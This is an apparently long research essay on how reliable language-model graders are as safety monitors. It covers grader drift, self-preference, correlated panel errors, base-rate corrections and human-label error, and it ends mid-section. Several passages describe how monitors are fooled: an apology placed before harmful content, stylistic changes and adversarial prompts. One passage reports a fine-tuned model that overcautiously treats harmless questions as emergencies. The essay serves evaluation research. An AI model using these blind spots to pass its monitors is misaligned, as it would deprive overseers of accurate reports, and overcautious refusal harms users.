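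When six graders scored each criterion in a separate call, their median halo on the Brazilian essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls may matter for safety audits in which one judge scores a transcript on dozens of dimensions. If the judge gives all the scores in one pass, a single blatant lie could raise the scores for unrelated faults. Scores on different dimensions would then correlate, and a reader might mistake this for evidence that the tested model is misaligned in general. Nobody appears to have tested this on safety transcripts, but an evaluator could do so with little effort by scoring some of them one dimension at a time.

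### New versions of the same grader

Developers replace their models every few months, and a grader's scoring may change when they do. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer graders on the same Brazilian essays. In all five pairs, the difference was larger than chance could explain.

| Change of grader | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
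| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes have no common direction, even within the Claude Sonnet series, so one update's change could not have been used to predict the next. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well. Similarly, a developer that upgraded its safety grader between two releases could report an improvement that came entirely from the grader.

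Agreement with humans changed along with severity in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change. An evaluator who tracks agreement therefore has some chance of noticing an update, but scoring the same essays with the old and new versions works better. With 20 essays, this check would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and about 100 essays would be enough for the smallest one.

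This check requires the old version, or at least its saved scores. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before the model had scored any of the English essay sets.

Comparing pairs of answers reveals little about how harsh or lenient a grader is, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can pick the same winner. Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on any of their tests, most of which used pairs. A developer could see the same result even if the grader's scores had shifted considerably.

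### Favouring their own output

Dubois and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which graders gave higher scores to text they had written. This self-preference is hard to measure because the text may deserve the higher scores. The regression framework handles this by estimating a separate effect for each combination of grader and tested model.

Suppose grader A gives model A an average score of 8 and model B an average of 6, while grader B gives them 6 and 7. Each grader scores the model from its own family higher, but we can't tell from these four averages which grader is biased. Now suppose human raters put model A ahead by 1 point. Grader A put it ahead by 2, so compared with the human raters it favoured its own model by 1 point. Grader B put model A behind by 1, so it favoured its own model by 2 points.

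In generalizability theory, self-preference is part of the model-by-grader variance. Anthropic's audit uses a Claude model to judge other Claude models. If that judge favoured all of them equally, it would bias comparisons with other companies' models but not comparisons among the Claude models. Dubois and colleagues only simulate self-preference, so their results don't show how large it is in current graders.

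### Do several graders make a panel?

Taking a majority vote among several graders adds little if they tend to be wrong about the same texts. If five graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.7, the majority will be right only 71% of the time, according to the formula that Yang and colleagues use for correlated votes.

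Real correlations can be that high or higher. Yang and colleagues had graders vote repeatedly on the same pairs of answers, and the errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax graders and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 graders. On that benchmark, predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by a median of 8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors and by less than 1 when they allowed for the correlation.

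Those votes came from one grader at a time, so their shared errors aren't surprising. Panels of different graders also did worse than independent errors would predict. Some texts are hard for everyone, so a panel of people would probably fall short as well. Mixed panels may still be useful, but three graders are worth fewer than three independent opinions. In RAND's test on agent transcripts, the best panel of three got 29 of 32 right, the same score that GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each got alone.

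Letting graders debate did no better. When Yang and colleagues had the weak Qwen3-4B debate the much stronger GLM-5.1, their final verdicts were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone. The final verdicts were right far more often than those in the first round, but some of that apparent improvement may have come from formatting failures that cleared up later, because the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict.

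The clearest sign of an error shared by graders from different companies is in Sunkavalli's data on English essays. All eleven graders were harsher than the trained human markers on all four sets of essays, by an average of 19% of the scale. The graders all used the same rubric prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, averaging their scores would not remove it. The generalizability formula divides the model-by-grader variance by the number of graders, which is right only if the graders' preferences are independent. A preference they all share remains in the average however many graders a developer adds, and the graders will agree with one another about it.

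## Do safety graders detect the behaviour or its surface signs?

Language models often open a refusal with an apology. A grader that treats every apologetic response as safe will be right most of the time, but it will misjudge a response that apologises and then gives the user what they asked for. Graders from different companies have probably been trained on many of the same kinds of refusal, so they could all learn this shortcut and agree on the same wrong scores.

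Researchers can look for shortcuts by checking whether graders do worse on criteria that require more inference. They can also change the surface of a response without changing its content, or give graders text unlike the text used to validate them.

### Stated and inferred criteria

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) turned published case descriptions of psychosis into first-person messages and sent 16 of them to four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion to produce gold labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.75, a Qwen model at 0.68 and Kimi K2 at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74.

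The graders' kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini matched the gold labels perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, and the majority vote reached 0.97. The majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. Each figure comes from just 64 replies, but the gap is large.

The difference makes sense, because a grader checking for a referral only has to find a mention of a therapist, a doctor or a helpline. To recognise embellishment, it has to infer what the user believes and whether the reply adds to that belief or only expresses sympathy. Mild cases are harder to classify than blatant ones, such as when Llama recommended a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", to a user who claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack from green shadows.

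*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in tests of refusals designed to support people in distress. A doctoral student in psychology, a business informatics student and a large Qwen 3.5 model each rated 50 responses. The table shows kappa for each pair of raters.

| Criterion | The two students | Grader and psychology student | Grader and other student |
|---|---|---|---|
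| Refuses the request | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Points to a helpline or other resource | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Uses a psychological strategy | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Fits the user's situation | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The difference in scales makes the contrast look larger than it is. The first two criteria were yes/no questions, while the last two used a scale from 1 to 5, and ordinary kappa counts 4 versus 5 as just as much of a disagreement as 1 versus 5. On both of the harder criteria, the grader was within one point of each student on at least 70% of responses. In the psychosis study, every criterion was a yes/no question, so a difference in scales can't explain the gap there.

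A larger study, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), fits the pattern less well. Four graders and three people with psychiatric training scored responses to 1,000 mental health conversations. The researchers averaged the scores for each of nine models and calculated how consistently graders and humans ranked them. The consistency ICCs were 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance, 0.84 to 0.91 for empathy, and only 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. Judging empathy surely takes as much inference as judging safety, so inference alone can't explain the low safety figures.

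A better explanation is that the nine models were about equally safe. Humans gave them average scores between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5 for safety, and between 3.07 and 4.51 for guidance. The variance between models was about six times larger for guidance, which by itself would give guidance a higher ICC. On single responses, all four graders were closer to the human scores on safety than on any other attribute, although this is easy when nearly everything gets a 5. Badawi and colleagues conclude that graders can't yet judge safety reliably, but their data are also compatible with competent graders, because the test included too few unsafe models to tell.

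### The grader, the people or the concept

If a grader and a person disagree about whether a response is deferential, the grader may have misclassified it, the person may have been careless, or "deferential" may mean different things to different readers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also need to know how well people agree with one another.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports all the relevant comparisons. Contreras collected 2,500 responses from 25 models to everyday requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses on five traits, and 151 online workers rated 300 of them. The table gives ICCs for single responses.

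| Trait | People with one another | Graders with one another | People with graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusing unclear requests) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity (unrequested disclaimers and offers) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Boldness (originality, firm opinions) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Deference (withholding its own judgement) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

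Graders agreed with one another more than people did on every trait. The real difference is larger than it looks, because the human figures are for an average of several ratings and the graders' figures are for a single rating. The figures in the last column are probably a little too high, because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the graders' scores.

For responsiveness, the problem seems to be the human ratings. If the average human rating has a reliability of only 0.18, even a perfect grader can't be expected to correlate with it above √0.18, or 0.42. The graders' correlations were about that high.

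For deference, however, random error explains only part of the disagreement between people and graders. The human reliability of 0.20 limits their correlation to 0.45, and the graders' own inconsistency lowers that limit to roughly 0.34, but the actual correlation was 0.14. People and graders were probably rating different things. Contreras suggests that the line between deferring and offering a judgement depends on conversational norms, which would also explain why the graders disagreed among themselves. The rubric would have to define deference before a better grader could solve this problem.

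The same reasoning applies to the earlier studies. In PsychoSafe, the grader agreed with each student about psychological strategy roughly as well as the students agreed with each other, so the low kappas are not evidence that the grader was worse than a person. In the psychosis study, Kimi's kappa of 0.56 does seem to reflect a weakness in Kimi, because two people and Gemini did much better on the same questions and replies. We can't make this comparison for embellishment, because the human kappa of 0.80 covers all seven questions together.

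A grader can be biased even where people disagree. The PsychoSafe grader's scores for psychological strategy were on average 0.94 points higher than the psychology student's and 0.56 points higher than the other student's. The psychology student gave very low scores to some short refusals that contained little more than a safety statement and a list of resources, but the grader rated them highly. It may have been responding to the signs of a supportive refusal rather than to the support itself. Barmina and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that the grader scored more leniently when the prompt gave the model little to work with, but they did not test it.

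Contreras found what looks like another surface cue, response length. The graders' verbosity ratings of the 25 models correlated 0.87 with the models' average response length in words, while the human ratings correlated 0.44. Contreras takes this as a sign that graders mostly measure length. But the human averages for verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this raises the human correlation to 0.44/√0.31, or about 0.79, so people may have relied on length nearly as much as the graders did, with more noise in their ratings.

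Contreras's most worrying result is that models' questionnaire ratings of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with graders' ratings of their behaviour but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement between the self-ratings and the graders. Contreras suggests that models may share an idea, acquired in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, a developer who checked a model's self-description against a grader's ratings would find impressive support for it that human raters wouldn't confirm. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the two correlations only just reached significance (p = 0.04) and Contreras didn't correct for testing five traits.

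### An apology at the start

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested surface cues directly. They added an apologetic sentence to the start of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects, and changed nothing else. In one example, a model apologises and says it can't respond, then writes the conspiracy tweets the user requested.

Eleven graders, all models from 2023 and 2024, then compared pairs of responses and marked one as safer or the pair as a tie. In one test, each pair was a response and a copy of it with an apology added, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In a more realistic test, the two responses came from different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when all its responses began with an apology.

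| Grader | Net preference for the apologetic twin | Change in a model's win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 |
| Command R | −49% | −8 |

The abstract gives the largest effect as 98%, which other papers have repeated. That figure applies only to pairs of nearly identical responses, where even a slight bias towards apologies can determine the grader's choice. One could also argue that a harmful response with an apology is very slightly safer than the same response without one. In the realistic test, the average change was about 6 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models without the model that gained behaving any more safely.

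Other cues mattered less. Longer wording and a closing offer of further help each changed win rates by no more than about 2 points. Fake citations, which the researchers expected graders to like, lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Among these cues, the order of the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points. Grading each pair in both orders cancels that effect but not the effect of an apology, because the apology is part of the response.

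High agreement with people did not guarantee that a grader would resist these cues, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why. Suppose that 80% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set contain an apology. A grader that detects apologies will do well on that set, as will one that detects safety, so the agreement figure doesn't show which of the two a grader is detecting. Unlike the illusory correlations that misled users of figure drawings, the link between apologies and safe responses is real, but the grader errs by relying on it where it no longer holds.

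Newer graders are less easily swayed by the order of answers, and may be less easily swayed by apologies too. But apologies are only one feature of style. *Know Thy Judge*, which examines several widely used safety graders, reports that changing the style of the output could raise the share of harmful responses they missed by as much as 0.24. Panels of graders helped in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, but even the best panels remained sensitive to some cues.

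### From validation to use

Developers usually validate a safety grader on a fixed set of labelled outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026; a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) compared graders with human majority votes on 596 outputs from one such set. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three general chat models were usually correct when they flagged an output, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. A developer who replaced the classifier with one of these chat models would therefore record far fewer harmful outputs, even if the tested model had not changed.

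A grader that does well on a validation set may do much worse on other material. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both plainly and through four kinds of adversarial prompt. They compared the verdicts of four specialised safety graders with human labels of the outputs. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time, three of the graders scored 51%, 54% and 59%.

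Accuracy depended on the combination of prompt and model being graded, and it also varied with the topic. On plain requests, one grader correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for a "harmful" verdict would not have helped much. For one grader, the chance that a harmful output from Llama scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the type of prompt.

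Some of the numbers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* conflict. The paper gives the total number of human labels as 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one passage. The lower figure is probably a typing error, since the researchers made 2,370 labels and hired labellers made 4,272, which add up to 6,642, and the abstract of the conference version gives the same total. The paper also describes 1,437 outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. If the counts are right, 22% were harmful, which fits the paper's remark that the higher the harm score, the fewer outputs received it. The graders' average accuracy is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption, and the paper gives no way to tell which is right.

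The human labels look fairly sound. The hired labellers had to pass a short quiz, and when the researchers reviewed 90 of the labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. If those 90 were typical, kappa would be about 0.85.

How the researchers chose the outputs matters more. Most adversarial prompts fail, so paying people to read every output would have been wasteful. Schwinn and colleagues first screened all the outputs with a fifth safety grader, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. Every harmless output in the sample is therefore one that this grader had wrongly flagged.

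An invented example shows how much this can lower accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the first grader flags 90 of them along with 90 harmless ones. A second grader with similar weaknesses might be right about 80 of the flagged harmful outputs but only 25 of the flagged harmless ones, which makes its accuracy on the flagged outputs 58%. The other 820 outputs are mostly plain refusals. If the second grader is right about 802 of them, its accuracy on all 1,000 is 91%.

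The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes hard cases, not ordinary traffic. We also can't tell from the sample how many harmful outputs the first grader missed. In the example it missed 10, and no person reads them. Still, a common safeguard against doubtful flags is to have another grader check them, and here that check was of little use.

Agreement between the four graders was also not a reliable sign that they were right, because they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some of the harmful requests. When three graders were wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too, with an accuracy as low as 17%.

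Schwinn and colleagues propose a benchmark limited to the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain comes from choosing the requests and measuring accuracy on the same data. If graders struggle most with subtle harms such as propaganda, leaving those harms out also makes the benchmark less valid, because it then measures something narrower than safety.

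### Different meanings of "harmful"

Some apparent grading errors are disagreements about definitions. Schwinn and colleagues told labellers to judge whether the model had complied, not whether its answer was correct. Instructions that would fail in practice counted as harmful, as did partial help surrounded by warnings. Other researchers they cite object to this approach because many supposed jailbreaks produce invented or useless content that adds little real danger. A grader that counts only accurate help as harmful will disagree with these labels whenever a model complies but gets the facts wrong.

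This difference can't explain the false alarms in the sample, though, because the labellers used the broader rule and still found 78% of the flagged outputs harmless. A rule that required usable content would have made that share even larger. An even broader definition, such as one that counts any discussion of a dangerous subject as harmful, could explain some of the false alarms. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar problem in one grader, which treated almost any advice in a regulated field as unsafe.

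The psychosis study shows how debatable a clear rule can be. Reese and colleagues developed their seven questions with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists. Under one question, challenging or questioning the user's delusion counts against a reply, because it might lead the user to look for more evidence for the delusion. But the paper also cites guidelines that tell clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Both may be right, since a therapist can do this over months with someone who trusts them, while a chatbot has only one message. Still, another panel of experts could reasonably have written the opposite rule. Under another question, any practical advice other than a referral counts against a reply, so a reply that recommends a good night's sleep would fail.

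A grader's agreement with the gold labels shows that it can apply these rules, but not that replies satisfying the rules are better for people with psychosis. That would take evidence about patients. The labels also came from two people without clinical training, although clinicians had advised them.

### How far explicit criteria help

The strongest evidence for graders comes from narrow questions with observable answers. Gemini made no errors about referrals in the psychosis study, and the PsychoSafe grader's verdicts on helplines matched one student's exactly. Reese and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which GPT-4o answered a separate yes/no question for each prompt. Two people who checked its verdicts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.96. But another study of mental health responses used broad criteria and a 10-point scale, and its graders hardly agreed with people.

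These comparisons span different studies, so they can't show how much each change contributed, but they suggest that developers should break up vague criteria where they can. Instead of asking whether a reply is "supportive", they could ask whether it names a source of help, whether it mentions something specific the user said, and whether it blames the user. If the questions are written for a single prompt, though, somebody has to write new ones for every new prompt.

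A model can also easily satisfy observable criteria without doing what they were meant to encourage. Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 7,000 examples built from 14 handwritten supportive refusals. Its refusal rate rose from 91% to 100%, and the share of responses that pointed to outside help rose from 65% to nearly 100%. But the average score for how well its responses fit the user's situation fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5.

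Graders and people agree poorly on the score for fit, so its fall is weak evidence by itself. But the researchers also read low-scoring responses and found that many followed a generic crisis script. The model sometimes treated harmless questions as emergencies or recommended the wrong kind of service. It sometimes responded to victims or witnesses as if they were planning to do harm, and urged them to reflect on their behaviour. Such a response can still pass both yes/no criteria, because it refuses and gives a helpline number.

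## How does grader error distort the reported rate of a rare behaviour?

Researchers often validate a sign of a rare disorder on equal numbers of patients and healthy people. A sign that does well in such a sample can be nearly useless in a clinic where few clients have the disorder. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most published signs met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues confused how often people with a disorder show a sign with how often people who show the sign have the disorder.

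The same confusion is easy to make with a safety grader. Suppose a grader flags 90% of unsafe outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The table shows the results when it grades 10,000 outputs.

| | Half are unsafe | 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Unsafe outputs missed | 500 | 10 |
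| Safe outputs flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Flagged rate | 47.5% | 5.85% |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

The grader is equally accurate in both columns. But in the second column, safe outputs are 99 times as common as unsafe ones, so wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones produces more than five false flags for every correct one.

This grader fails Meehl and Rosen's standard on the rare behaviour because it grades about 95% of the outputs correctly, while a program that passed everything would grade about 99% correctly. But that comparison treats a false alarm and a missed unsafe output as equally bad, which few safety evaluators would accept. The grader is also good at finding unsafe outputs. Someone who reads the 585 flagged outputs will find 90 unsafe ones, whereas 585 chosen at random would contain about six.

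The flagged rate of 5.85% is nearly six times the true rate of 1%, so it is a mistake to report it as the rate of unsafe behaviour. The flagged rate also hides progress, because if the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls only to 5.43%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion. Some flags come from unsafe outputs that the grader catches and the rest from safe outputs that it flags by mistake, so

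flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests in medicine.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model graders. They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels. For most true rates, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

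They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, it reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The corrected intervals were also reliable, but they spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The corrected rate is less reliable when the behaviour is rare, because the formula subtracts the grader's false-flag rate from an observed rate of nearly the same size. Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 outputs, estimates the grader's error rates from 500 safe and 100 unsafe outputs labelled by people, and gets a corrected rate of 1%, plus or minus 2.3 points. Over 90% of the variance in that estimate comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate.

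*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The grader had correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-flag rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. Whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%, the correction formula gave a negative rate, which the researchers set to zero. They included the uncertainty about the grader in their intervals. Without such an interval, a reader could easily mistake a corrected rate of zero for evidence that the behaviour never happens.

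### One correction for two models

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every model's outputs. Suppose a second model is also unsafe 1% of the time, but its blunter style leads the grader to flag 7% of its safe outputs. Its flagged rate is then 0.009 + 0.0693, or 7.83%. An evaluator who reuses the specificity measured on the first model will calculate

(0.0783 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.033

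so the second model will seem more than three times as unsafe as the first. The uncorrected rates differed by 1.98 points and the corrected ones differ by 2.33, so the correction has made a false difference larger. This is because it divides the difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is less than 1 for any imperfect grader that beats guessing. With a J of 0.3, the false difference would more than triple.

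*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real graders. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large graded their answers.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
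| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that made this wrong ranking look certain. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

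Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report J for each model, the difference in J between models, and whether the models shared a correction. If these figures look bad, evaluators should weaken their claims rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable result. A shared correction can still mislead when the figures look good. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader's J didn't differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

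The difference in J is an especially weak check for rare behaviours. In the invented example, J falls only from 0.85 to 0.83 while the estimated rate triples. Comparing false-flag rates directly would be better, but an evaluator would need human labels for about 2,200 safe outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 7%.

### Adding a random sample of human labels

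An evaluator can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label a random subset of each model's outputs. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the subset to measure how far the grader's rate is from the human one:

estimate = grader's rate on the unlabelled outputs − (grader's rate on the subset − human rate on the subset)

Suppose the grader flags 5.85% of the unlabelled outputs. In a random subset of 1,000, the grader flags 60 and people judge 11 to be unsafe, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from 5.85% gives an estimated unsafe rate of 0.95%. Because the subset is random, its gap is on average the same as the gap in the other outputs, whatever kinds of errors the grader makes.

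This no longer holds if the evaluator adds unsafe outputs to the subset. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it still works when the subset has a different base rate, as long as the grader is equally accurate on both sets of outputs. The grader's accuracy may differ on a deliberately collected set, because the unsafe outputs that are easiest to collect may also be the easiest to grade.

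Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples where the human-labelled subset is random. They also analyse a tuned version, PPI++, which gives the grader less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels. The table applies their formulas to the grader from the start of this section, assuming a true rate of 1%, human labels for 1,500 random outputs, and a far larger number of outputs scored only by the grader.

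| Method | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.50 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.11 |
| PPI++ | ±0.47 |

Both of the simpler corrections do worse than using human labels alone, because the grader's many false flags add more noise than its verdicts remove. PPI++ does slightly better than human labels alone, but only by giving the grader a weight of 0.15. It needs about 13% fewer human labels for the same precision. With the same grader, it would need 72% fewer if half of the outputs were unsafe.

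Lee and colleagues also found that a grader has to be very accurate for its results to be worth correcting. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels alone, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler attributes this to the poor grader. But a poor grader should mainly make PPI++ rely on the human labels, so an unlucky choice of labelled questions may be a better explanation.

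### Labelling what the grader passed

A grader is more useful for a rare behaviour if it helps decide which outputs people read. The evaluator can draw one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the passed ones, then weight the results by the size of each group:

true rate = flagged share × unsafe share of flagged + passed share × unsafe share of passed

In the example, this is 0.0585 × 0.154 + 0.9415 × 0.0011, or 1%. With 750 labels in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.27 points, roughly half of what 1,500 purely random labels would give. (The margin is approximate, because 750 passed outputs would contain only about one unsafe one.)

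Labels on flagged outputs measure the grader's precision but not how many unsafe outputs it misses. Measuring the misses requires labelling passed outputs too, even though nearly all of them are safe. Suppose a grader catches 90% of one model's unsafe outputs and 30% of another's, because the second model surrounds its harmful help with warnings. If the true rates are 1% and 3%, people who check the flagged outputs will find that confirmed unsafe ones make up 0.9% of each model's total, and the models will look equally safe. Among the passed outputs, however, about 0.1% of the first model's and 2.2% of the second's are unsafe.

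In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that appeared most successful ranked last after correction for the grader's precision. This correction does not account for any successes the grader missed.

Checking a small sample of passed outputs also leaves the true rate uncertain. If people read 300 of them and find nothing unsafe, up to about 1% of the passed outputs could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. With the 0.9% that the grader caught, the true rate could be as high as 1.8%.

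### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections move the estimate towards what the human labellers would have reported. Suppose the labellers catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. If 1% of outputs are actually unsafe, the labellers will report a rate of 0.009 + 0.0099, or 1.89%. An evaluator who corrects a grader perfectly against their labels will report the same rate.

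If experts have carefully settled the right answers for a separate sample, the evaluator can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the labellers too: (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) gives 1% again. A first step that takes less work is for experts to recheck every output that the labellers called unsafe. In a random sample of 1,500, that would be about 28 outputs, including about 15 false alarms. Rechecking them would not find the unsafe outputs that the labellers missed.

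Experts can't settle some disagreements about labels, because the rubric has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose 1% of outputs are clearly toxic, and another 4% are toxic on one reasonable reading but not on another. If people must answer yes or no, and say yes to half of the borderline cases, their labels give a rate of 3%. A grader that flags only the clear cases will seem to miss two-thirds of toxic outputs, and correcting for these apparent misses will raise its rate from 1% to 3%. Both rates are defensible, because they reflect different ways of handling the borderline cases.

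*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that yes/no labels don't contain enough information to determine how many cases were borderline. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Whoever uses the results can then decide how to count the borderline cases. A content moderator, for example, might want to remove them all. In the researchers' experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, graders chosen with single-answer labels performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with multiple-answer labels.

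Human labels can also differ because some raters are harsher than others. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used a many-facet Rasch model to adjust for this in a set of news summaries published by OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four 7-point scales. For summaries scored by two raters, weighted kappas were only 0.31 to 0.50, partly because the raters gave so many top marks.

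On the raw scores, T5 ranked highest among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong model.

The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking calls for caution. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately to each source of summaries, which may have put the adjusted scores on slightly different scales. An evaluator who wants to compare models after such an adjustment should fit the Rasch model to all their summaries together, with enough shared raters to link the scores.

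## Which reliability checks from consumer research transfer to language-model graders?

Consumer researchers took up projective techniques in 1950, when the psychologist Mason Haire wanted to know why many women didn't buy instant coffee. Most of those he asked said they disliked the flavour, but Haire suspected this was just an easy answer. So he gave 100 women a shopping list of seven items and asked each of them to describe the woman who bought the groceries.

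Half the women saw a shopping list that included Nescafé instant coffee. The other half saw the same list with Maxwell House ground coffee instead, and neither group knew about the other list. Haire then coded the descriptions for the traits they mentioned. Anderson reports the results in *List Valence and Haire's Shopping List Projective Technique* (1975).

| The shopper is... | Maxwell House list | Nescafé list |
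|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 4% | 48% |
| A poor planner | 12% | 48% |
| Thrifty | 16% | 4% |
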